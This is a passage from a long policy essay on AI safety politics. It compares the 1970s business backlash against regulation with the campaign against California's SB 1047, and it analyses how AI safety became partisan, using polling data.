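This evidence disproves Schmitt's claim that people forgot the memorandum soon after a newspaper columnist leaked it in September 1972. Some writers claim the memorandum had much more influence. Heer (2024), in *The Powell Memo Helped Create Project 2025*, calls it an inspiration for Fox News and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. His main evidence about Fox is that Roger Ailes, who later founded the channel, spoke at a task force meeting in Dallas about how advertisers could influence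 television. That shows Ailes knew people in the task force, but he could have founded Fox without it.

The link between the Powell memorandum and the victories of 1978 is also missing. The task force concentrated on education and publicity, while a lobbying campaign led by the Roundtable defeated the consumer agency. The Roundtable's forerunner was two years older than the memorandum. Washington and Lee University's *Powell Memorandum* notes that only a select few within the Chamber had seen the document before it leaked. Without Powell, there would almost certainly still have been a Roundtable, hundreds of corporate PACs and many new lobbyists. Financial History calls his contribution "more rhetorical than conspiratorial", which seems about right.

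The Powell memorandum's reputation matters for AI because a written plan makes opposition look more coordinated, and more dependent on a single trigger, than it was. Historians still disagree about the memorandum's effects fifty years later, so advocates should be careful about using Leading the Future's press releases to explain the group.

### Which laws lasted

Congress has repealed none of the major statutes of 1970 to 1976. It expanded the Clean Air Act in 1990, under a Republican president. According to the publisher's summary of Waterhouse's *Lobbying America*, many of the business coalition's main goals on regulation and taxes "remained unfulfilled".

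The next round of bills did much worse. Congress never created the general consumer agency or passed the 1978 labor reform. In 2010 it did create an agency to protect consumers of financial products, over the Chamber's opposition, but only after a financial crisis and with much narrower responsibilities.

This pattern exists partly because American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one. In 1978 a minority of senators blocked labor reform by refusing to end debate. A few years later, the same system protected the Clean Air Act, because repealing it required majorities in both houses. Each law passed before business had organized became the status quo and gained the same protection.

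Business also became less united once it had won. In 1982 the Roundtable called for reversing some of Reagan's tax cuts to reduce the deficit, and the Chamber, whose smaller members valued the cuts more, broke with it. Waterhouse remarks that business leaders had defined themselves in the 1970s by what they opposed. With Reagan in office, they had to agree on which policies to support.

According to New America's *There Wasn't Always This Much Corporate Lobbying*, many companies became more involved in politics after their victories, when they could have withdrawn and saved the money. The lobbyists they had hired spent the 1980s showing them what else they could gain in Washington. The Chamber alone spent almost $1 billion on lobbying between 1998 and 2013, according to Elinson.

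Much of the damage from the backlash fell outside the policies that had provoked it. The labor bill of 1978 had nothing to do with pollution or product safety, yet it failed partly because environmental and consumer rules had united large and small companies. Consumer advocates lost to an organization that executives had founded to fight construction unions. Anyone who counts only what happened to the original laws will miss the damage that a backlash can do elsewhere.

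### What the Clean Air Act was worth

Of the laws that survived, the value of the Clean Air Act is the easiest to judge. In October 1997 the EPA sent Congress a study, *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, which compared a scenario that followed actual history with one in which pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970. The agency used an economic model to estimate how industry would have developed without the act, then calculated the extra pollution and how dirty the air would have become. It used medical and other research to estimate the likely effects on health, crops and visibility, and assigned them dollar values.

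The EPA estimated the benefits of the Clean Air Act at between $5.6 trillion and $49.4 trillion in 1990 dollars, with a mean of $22.2 trillion. The direct costs of complying with the act and running it were $523 billion. The mean estimate is more than 42 times that cost, and the low and high estimates are 10.7 and 94.5 times it. According to the EPA's summary of the study, another 205,000 Americans would have died prematurely by 1990 without the controls.

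Several economists objected. Before the study appeared, Robert Crandall, Frederick Rueter and Wilbur Steger had complained in *Clearing the Air* that Congress had tightened air pollution law for more than twenty years without asking for a systematic analysis of its effects. The job of evaluating the policy had then gone to the agency that ran it. *An Analysis of the Use of EPA's Clean Air Benefit Estimates* makes the more serious criticism that the trillions of dollars in estimated benefits depend on "a few arbitrary assumptions" about how much cleaner air improves health and what those improvements are worth. It argues that equally plausible assumptions could reduce the benefits to a fraction of the EPA's figure.

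The EPA's two most questionable assumptions are that the correlations between pollution and death are causal, and that nobody would have tightened controls after 1970 without the federal act. Some states and cities surely would have, so the second assumption credits the act with improvements that would have happened anyway. The EPA left out some benefits it could not measure, such as less damage to ecosystems and fewer illnesses from toxic air pollutants, but it also left out possible harm to investment and innovation.

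The critics would need a very large correction to reverse the result. At the mean estimate, costs equal about 2.4 percent of the benefits:

523 billion / 22,200 billion ≈ 0.024.

So the true benefits would have to be less than one-fortieth of the mean estimate to fall below the act's direct costs. Even from the bottom of the EPA's range, they would have to fall by more than 90 percent. Cutting the mean by four-fifths would still leave benefits of over $4 trillion. Later research focuses less on a single total. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of what federal rules did and concludes, among other things, that trading pollution permits cut emissions more, and more cheaply, than conventional mandates.

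If these estimates are roughly right, the Clean Air Act was worth passing despite the backlash, unless it provoked losses in other areas worth trillions of dollars. The defeat of the consumer agency cannot plausibly have cost that much. Blaming the business mobilization for decades of weaker unions and rising inequality could give a far larger total, but the act caused only a small part of that mobilization.

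Even when a statute survives, administrations can differ in how they apply it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* criticizes the EPA for no longer quantifying the benefits of its proposed regulations while still emphasizing the costs to industry. This practice can make a law seem not worth its cost, even if Congress never amends it.

### How the AI case compares

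As in the 1970s, company leaders in AI have built new organizations instead of relying only on existing trade groups. The Roundtable collected $1.9 million in membership fees in 1974, or roughly $12 million in today's money. Leading the Future raised about ten times that inflation-adjusted amount within its first year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the Roundtable's members also paid for their own lobbyists and the Roundtable did not try to win elections. Still, the experience of the 1970s suggests that such organizations will look for new work after their first fight ends.

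The AI industry is less united than business was in the 1970s. Waterhouse attributes that earlier unity to new laws that imposed costs on all businesses. SB 53 puts its main duties on a few of the largest developers, one of which supported it, so it looks more like the older regulation that divided industries. The failure of the Roundtable's general reform also shows how quickly lighter treatment for small firms can split a business coalition.

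AI safety advocates also have much less to defend. The Clean Air Act cost companies and government about $26 billion a year on average, in 1990 dollars, and the EPA could point to large reductions in lead and smoke. Congress has passed no comparable AI safety law, and SB 53 requires far less of developers. If a law this light provokes a reaction anywhere near as strong as that of the 1970s, its benefits are far less likely to outweigh the harm.

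The timing may matter most. More than seven years passed between the signing of the Clean Air Act and the defeats of 1978, long enough for companies to install equipment and for agencies to hire staff and write rules. Biden's executive order on AI lasted fifteen months. Advocates in the 1970s had also won most of their major statutes before the corporate PACs appeared. Leading the Future launched in the summer of 2025, when neither California nor New York had a frontier AI law in force and there was no federal one to repeal. Opponents of AI rules can therefore use the advantage that stopped the consumer agency, since blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than repealing a law.

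## Accelerationism and the campaign against California's SB 1047

Blocking a bill is easier than repealing a law, and opponents of AI safety rules first used that advantage on a large scale in 2024, against SB 1047. By then, an ideology hostile to AI safety had spread online, and some of California's best-connected investors had adopted it.

### Accelerationism and the manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with Twitter posts by pseudonymous users, the best known of whom went by Beff Jezos. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and think safety rules do more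 harm than good. The founders of e/acc also argued from physics that nature favors civilizations that use ever more energy, and that holding technology back is therefore futile and wrong.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) was at first mostly jokes and online arguments, with no lobbyists and no bill to oppose. It became more important when investors took it up. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their Twitter names.

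In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his firm's website. Fortune (2023) described it as a 5,000-word sequel to his June essay "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he had compared people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition, some of them sincere and others hoping to profit. In the manifesto he argued that AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. He called such deaths "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. He put "existential risk" on a list of ideas he considered enemies of technology, along with sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety, but made little attempt to rebut the case for catastrophic risk. He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas and "not bad people".

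The manifesto appeared two weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the policy wins cannot have provoked it, though the campaigning that led to them might have.

In the same month, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought the foundation was steering Congress toward speculative dangers and away from present harms. In December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped shape Biden's order. Within two months, the first big policy win had drawn attention to the people behind it, and Andreessen's allies could now attack their organizations as well as the ideas he had already attacked.

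### From nine opponents to more than 150

Wiener's office began consulting people in the technology industry in the fall of 2023, and he introduced SB 1047 the following February. Trade associations were the first to organize against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill on April 2, and that week CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible and said AI safety was a matter for the federal government. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Newsom was already wary, and at a symposium that month he told lawmakers they had an obligation to lead but could put the state in a perilous position by regulating too much.

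In June the bill moved to the Assembly, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made it stricter in some ways, for example by requiring outside audits from 2028. Meta sent Wiener a letter that month arguing that the bill would deter innovation. By early July Andreessen Horowitz had published an open letter against it, and Y Combinator was circulating another that more than 130 startup founders eventually signed. Wiener replied publicly to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by the two firms.

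Goldman (2024) interviewed both sides in mid-July for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told her. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive, because the sponsors had tried to stick to very reasonable demands. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had set up another co-sponsor, was less surprised, as he thought venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill whatever its content.

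Opponents from outside the industry came forward in August. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, came out against the bill, as Google Brain founder Andrew Ng and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, already had. In mid-August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Silicon Valley representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren as opponents. OpenAI came out against the bill about a week before the Assembly vote.

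Legislative staff list the groups that take a position on each bill, and these lists show how fast the balance between supporters and opponents of SB 1047 changed. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an archive of the bill's progress, has the April list, and Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* has the August tally.

| Stage | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
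| Senate Judiciary Committee, April | 41 | 9 |
| Assembly privacy committee, June | 39 | 19 |
| Final Senate vote, late August | Fewer than a third as many as opponents | More than 150 |

The June figures leave out four groups that asked for amendments, and the August tally includes individuals such as members of Congress, so the two are not quite comparable. The counts are also a poor guide to influence. Many early supporters were small AI safety nonprofits and startups, while the June opponents included associations of fuel retailers, land-title companies and traffic-barricade rental firms. These associations probably signed up because the Chamber of Commerce asked them to. Still, the number of opponents rose more than fifteenfold in five months, mainly after the venture capital firms got involved, while the number of supporters barely grew.

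Olson's theory that organizing is easiest for a few firms with large stakes explains why Meta and OpenAI fought the bill. It explains less well why startup founders opposed it, since the bill would not have bound most of them. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told Pluribus News that the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies. A firm with stakes in hundreds of startups can ask all their founders for a signature at once, so the founders don't have to organize themselves.

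The campaign against SB 1047 was a counter-mobilization by elites, with almost no sign of mass backlash. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, reports a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support in both parties and among tech workers. An earlier poll by opponents had used heavily loaded wording.

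### The arguments and the replies

Opponents objected that the bill would make developers liable for what strangers did with their models. The Chamber of Commerce wanted responsibility to rest with the user who intended the harm. The Y Combinator letter went further, claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. This was misleading, because the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which would have punished lying about safety tests, not failing to predict a crime. Wiener answered that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the June text also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost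 $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

Gandhi thought liability explained the intensity of the reaction. He told Local News Matters that tech companies were not used to the standards that apply to almost every other American product and were terrified of them.

The dispute over open models was more technical. A developer of an open model publishes its weights, so that anyone can download and change it. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, which is impossible once thousands of people have copies. The Assembly committee fixed this by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls. A harder problem remained. Under the bill, a developer stayed responsible for a modified version of its model unless someone had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, nearly a third of the amount that brought a model under the bill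 in the first place. A much smaller change can alter how a model behaves. The committee's analysts cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), begin to have an effect, and a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion:

13,000,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 65,000,000.

An outsider might change a model using one sixty-five-millionth as much data as its original training used, and the developer would be responsible for the result. The open-source advocates had a valid objection to this. The analysts also doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions, and they proposed letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

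The opponents' predictions were less reliable. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway.

Opponents also argued that the bill would hurt startups. Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "chilling effect" on small businesses. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the rules would entrench the largest developers. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, so the great majority of startups would have no new duties. He also reminded founders that people in the industry had predicted an exodus from California before the state passed its 2018 privacy law, and that the exodus never happened. The claim about entrenchment became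 harder to believe once Google, Meta and OpenAI, which would supposedly have benefited, had all opposed the bill.

Many opponents said that Congress, not California, should regulate AI. In April a coalition of trade associations pointed out that Biden's executive order already required safety reports and that federal agencies were writing guidelines for testing. The coalition was using one of the safety advocates' wins as an argument against their next bill. Wiener said he had no confidence that Congress would act, and that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Hendrycks also argued for a statute because a future administration could rescind an order. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed the bill.

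A last group of critics, including Ng, wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The bill's supporters answered that this would not work for the dangers they had in mind, because a terrorist group adapting a model to build a weapon would not comply with California's rules on its use.

### The amendments and the veto

In August lawmakers rewrote the bill to meet some of these objections. They dropped the penalty of perjury and the proposed Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have reviewed developers' certificates. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a weaker standard than the earlier "reasonable assurance." But they made the bill stricter by moving the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026.

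Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that such regulation was premature, and the company had then offered support in return for amendments. After the changes, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The organized opposition did not change its position. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated August 23, the Chamber and its allies told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. The bill failed despite the amendments, and a campaign that rejects any amended version gives sponsors little reason to offer further changes.

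The final version passed at the end of August with nine senators opposed, up from one in May. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom's objection that the bill selected models by size and cost became the best-known part of his veto message. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it rested on too little empirical evidence. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the evidence-based approach he preferred.

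Of the opponents' main arguments, only the one about regulating uses is prominent in Newsom's veto message. He did not mention liability or open models, and he rejected the claim that regulation should be left to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it.

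Supporters of the bill suspected that Newsom had other motives for the veto. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Two other wealthy opponents, Tan and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, may have had similar influence. This account is plausible, but it comes from the losing side's anonymous sources, and a donation three years earlier does not show why Newsom vetoed the bill. His warning in May, before the investors' campaign had really begun, suggests he was already inclined against strict rules. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto, reasoning that Newsom saw the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. The campaign probably made the veto easier, but nobody outside the governor's office can say whether it was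 decisive.

### What the campaign left behind

Opponents of SB 1047 came out of the fight with new contacts. Venture firms had learned to mobilize their startups, and trade associations had worked alongside open-source developers and well-known academics. Senior Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed a bill from their own party's state legislators, which would help anyone who later sought federal preemption. Andreessen Horowitz later became a founding donor of Leading the Future.

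They also had tested messages. "Leave it to Washington" and "this will kill startups" work against nearly any state AI bill, whatever its details.

The bill's opponents also criticized the people behind it. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the technology outlet Pirate Wires, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that effective altruists had captured the senator. He named Hendrycks as the intellectual force behind the bill and reported that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million. He traced Wiener's ties to the movement to Open Philanthropy's grants for housing reform, a cause Wiener championed. Ball also noted that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under the bill. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake, which the bill's supporters valued at about $20 million.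 Supporters made the same kind of accusation, pointing out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's startup.

Andreessen's manifesto had attacked only ideas, but by the end of the fight opponents were attacking named people and their donors. They could easily attack the same targets over the next bill, however different it was.

The safety side gained allies too. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and socialist magazines that had dismissed AI safety as industry hype covered the bill sympathetically. After the veto, some advocates proposed allying with unions and critics of disinformation behind one much broader AI bill. Ball urged them not to. He called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress, warned that it could become "just another generic left-wing cause", and suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency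 rules and protections for whistleblowers. At least one leading opponent was therefore open to a compromise, and SB 53 later resembled the one he described.

Leicht's *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* was gloomier about the damage. Before the fight, he argued, advocates could present safety rules as common sense that even the companies accepted, so politicians risked little by supporting them. Now anyone who proposed a rule could expect organized opposition. The fight would have had this effect even if Newsom had signed the bill, but the veto left advocates with a polarized debate and no law. Describing the bill as minimal had also backfired, because politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety must be weak if even a modest bill could not become law in California.

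Leicht's central claim is that the debate over SB 1047 was "the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get", because the safety coalition was already fairly well established and its opponents were not. In later fights, he argued, the opposition would be ready from the start. He did not conclude that the push had been a mistake, since a strategy can fail without having been wrong.

Some of Leicht's predictions have not held up. He expected the veto of SB 1047 to discredit computing thresholds, yet SB 53 kept the same threshold a year later. SB 53 also passed more easily than SB 1047, although it asked for much less. Leicht seems to have been more accurate about the opposition, which entered the next round with money and a list of targets.

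If he is right that opponents are weakest at the beginning, speed matters a great deal. SB 1047 had more than four times as many registered supporters as opponents in April, but that lead was gone by August. A California bill takes most of a year to reach the governor, which gave the investors enough time to build opposition.

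## How AI safety became tied to a party

The fight over SB 1047 was largely among Democrats, but in Washington the same ideas were becoming associated with the Democratic Party. By early 2025, senior Republicans were treating AI safety as a holdover from the Biden administration, although most Republican voters wanted rules for AI.

### How partisan coding works

Partisan coding is the process by which voters and politicians come to see a position as belonging to one party. It starts when a president, a candidate or a popular commentator takes a side in public. Few people have time to find out what a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is for, so many rely on this cue instead. This is often sensible, since a voter who agrees with a party on most matters will probably agree with it on the next one.

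Legislators have stronger reasons to follow their party's leaders. A Republican who votes for a rule that a Republican president has attacked risks a primary challenge and gains little, because hardly any constituents will hear about the vote. Legislators' staff also check who else supports a proposal before recommending it.

The partisan cue can outlast the policy because it attaches to words, organizations and people. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, describes the reaction as "isn't this exactly what the other guys wanted last year". He thinks this reaction reliably defeats clever reframing and that a quick search will show which side an expert took on SB 1047. He doubts that advocates would gain much by renaming safety "security", because congressional staff would soon notice the same people making the same requests.

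Republicans tend to be warier of business regulation and might like AI rules less even if no leader had ever mentioned them, so a gap between the parties does not by itself show that AI safety has become tied to a party. Better evidence would be a party's supporters changing their minds about a rule after its leaders took a position on it, while the rule stayed the same.

### From Biden's order to the Paris speech

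Little in the core safety provisions of Executive Order 14110 was distinctively Democratic. They relied on the Defense Production Act, which Trump had used during the pandemic, and dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. But a Democratic president signed the order a year before an election, and the order also included a section on equity and civil rights. Republicans who disliked that section had a reason to reject the whole order.

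In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as "dangerous", a hindrance to innovation, and a way of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Few voters probably read the passage, but it gave Republican candidates and future officials an agreed position, and Trump revoked the order on the day he took office.

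Vice President JD Vance made the word "safety" a partisan cue, as the order already was. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI Safety Summit. Vance also warned that when a huge company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This argument may have mattered more, because it gave Republicans who distrust large technology companies a reason to oppose rules for them.

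Democrats did little to defend the policies that Vance was attacking. Leicht noted that few had campaigned on AI regulation or tried to protect the AI Safety Institute. He concluded that safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not Democratic enough to return when the party regained power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who describes a similar problem for effective altruists (EAs). According to the official, people in Silicon Valley place them just to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of big business, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

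### Sacks's campaign against "doomers" and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host whom Trump had appointed to lead policy on AI and cryptocurrency, spread the cue most actively. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) describes him as the leader of Washington's accelerationists, who had almost entirely displaced Biden's AI advisers by July 2025. Those advisers had included specialists in fairness and civil rights as well as people worried about catastrophic risk, two groups that had often disagreed but lost their influence at the same time.

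In August 2025 Sacks declared that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that people who feared AI had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, but that several companies' models were performing about equally well. This is a fair point against one forecast, but it does not address the risk that any of several similar models could help someone build a weapon.

That October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks attacked Anthropic, which had supported the law. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had just published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors, blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy", and said it was using Democratic states to bring in "woke AI". Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy and that SB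 53 spared smaller companies.

Amodei made the stronger argument about startups. But Anthropic had hired former Biden officials, including the first director of the AI Safety Institute, so Sacks could easily portray it as a Democratic company. Patashnik advises reformers to divide their opponents, and SB 53 had done so. Sacks's campaign showed how this can harm a firm that sides with reformers, and other developers deciding whether to support a safety bill must have noticed.

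### Whether advocates should have waited for Republicans

Some people who lobbied Congress for AI safety rules partly blame their own side for tying the issue to a party. They argue that because an executive order can't have co-sponsors, advocates who backed one were choosing a party. They say advocates should have endorsed only proposals that some Republicans had already publicly supported.

These critics also think the order offered too little in return. It required companies to report the results of their safety tests, but a company could report that a model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. To prevent that, advocates would need further laws, which would require votes from the Republicans the order had bypassed.

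Other advocates reply that almost nobody expected Congress to pass a significant AI law soon. If dangerous systems were only a few years away, they argue, an order that took effect at once was worth more than a better bill that might never pass. They also say that a company that has to report bad results has a reason to fix them. And they credit the order with making it normal to discuss rules on how companies train models, which few politicians had considered before.

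Advocates had at least one Republican to work with. In September 2023, weeks before Biden signed the order, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework for licensing the developers of advanced AI. Congress never enacted it, so the reply seems right that holding out for a bipartisan law would probably have meant no federal reporting duty in 2024. But the critics are right that advocates could have sought more Republican endorsements while the White House was drafting its order. Doing so would not have delayed the order, and it might have made the order harder to describe as left-wing.

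The two sides also disagree about how deep Republican opposition goes. One lobbyist found that Republican staff in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to learn the administration's position. If that was typical, much of the resistance in Congress was deference to the White House and could fade quickly once the White House changed its position.

### Whether voters followed

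Polls that repeat a question are the best test of whether voters followed the cue. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

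The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asks people about specific rules after giving them a briefing and the arguments on both sides. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults that repeated questions from March 2024 about rules for AI that makes important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive pollster Navigator Research, updates a question the group had asked ten months earlier for its *Views of AI and Data Centers*.

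| Question | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 to 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, 2024 to 2026 | Pew Research Center | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% |
| Require a government test before use, 2024 to 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | 76% to 84% | 88% to 81% |
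| Allow government audits, 2024 to 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | 74% to 82% | 82% to 78% |
| Require disclosure of training data to the government, 2024 to 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | 67% to 77% | 81% to 76% |
| Want more regulation of AI, December 2025 to October 2026 | Navigator Research | 59% to 61% | 63% to 74% |

The drop in Republicans' concern about AI is the best sign that voters followed their leaders. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, but their concern fell by 9 points over the two years in which Trump and the technology industry grew closer. Greater familiarity with chatbots is a less likely explanation, because Democrats also became more familiar with them and grew more worried.

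Confidence in the government mostly reflects who runs it. In 2024, under Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, they were 13 points less likely, a swing of 29 points. This could have happened without either party's supporters changing their minds about AI.

Support for specific rules moved in the direction opposite to what partisan coding would predict. Between March 2024 and August 2025, Republicans adopted their platform, Trump revoked the order and Vance spoke in Paris. Yet Republican support for tests, audits and disclosure rose by 8 to 10 points, while Democratic support fell by 4 to 7. Perhaps some Democrats no longer trusted a government under Trump to run the tests. These changes are imprecise because the 2025 sample came from opt-in online panels, the 2024 results describe voters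 rather than all adults, and the margin of error for one party's supporters is more than four points. Still, if the cue had turned Republican voters against government testing, a drop should have been visible.

In Navigator's surveys the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13, entirely because Democrats moved. Republican support barely changed.

### Why the gap depends on the question

When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and speed, Democrats and Republicans give similar answers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, found in June that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans wanted required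 guardrails, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst expected the parties to split over strict regulation but found nearly equal support, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

The partisan gap is much wider when people are asked to judge what is happening now. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Democrats but only 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a 22-point gap on the pace of development in a September survey of 2,140 adults. A Republican who says the government has done too little is criticizing Trump, which many will hesitate to do whatever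 they think of AI.

China also divides the parties. In a May Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters would accept stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead over China, but that Republicans were more opposed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Opponents of safety rules can therefore gain more among Republicans by talking about China than by attacking safety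 itself.

To measure the cue directly, researchers could describe one rule to everyone, such as mandatory testing of the largest models, tell some people at random that Trump supports it and others that he opposes it, and compare their answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close. This preregistered study described deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and then asked people about AI policy. One sample of 1,477 people rated Republicans 5.4 out of 7 and Democrats 2.45, so they must have been mostly Republicans. On a scale from 1 for a strong focus on safety to 7 for a strong focus on innovation, they averaged 3.14. About 41 percent agreed that the development of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being.

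In the study, reading about deception increased support for stopping AI development but did little harm to the party responsible. The study varied who misused AI but not who backed a rule, so it cannot be used to estimate how many Republicans would abandon a safety rule because Trump opposed it.

Voters also had not settled on which party would handle AI better. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats ahead on handling AI, 42 percent to 29 percent. Two weeks earlier, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, had reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Labow reports 23 percent for Democrats, 21 percent for Republicans and 39 percent for neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that only about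 half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better.

### Republicans who want rules

Republican politicians were more divided than the White House's language suggested. Weigel (2025) notes in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that all but one Republican senator had voted with every Democrat against a federal ban on state AI laws. When the idea returned that November, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, one of Trump's best-known allies until they fell out that month, insisted that states must keep the right to regulate AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy, describing him as a representative of Big Tech whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

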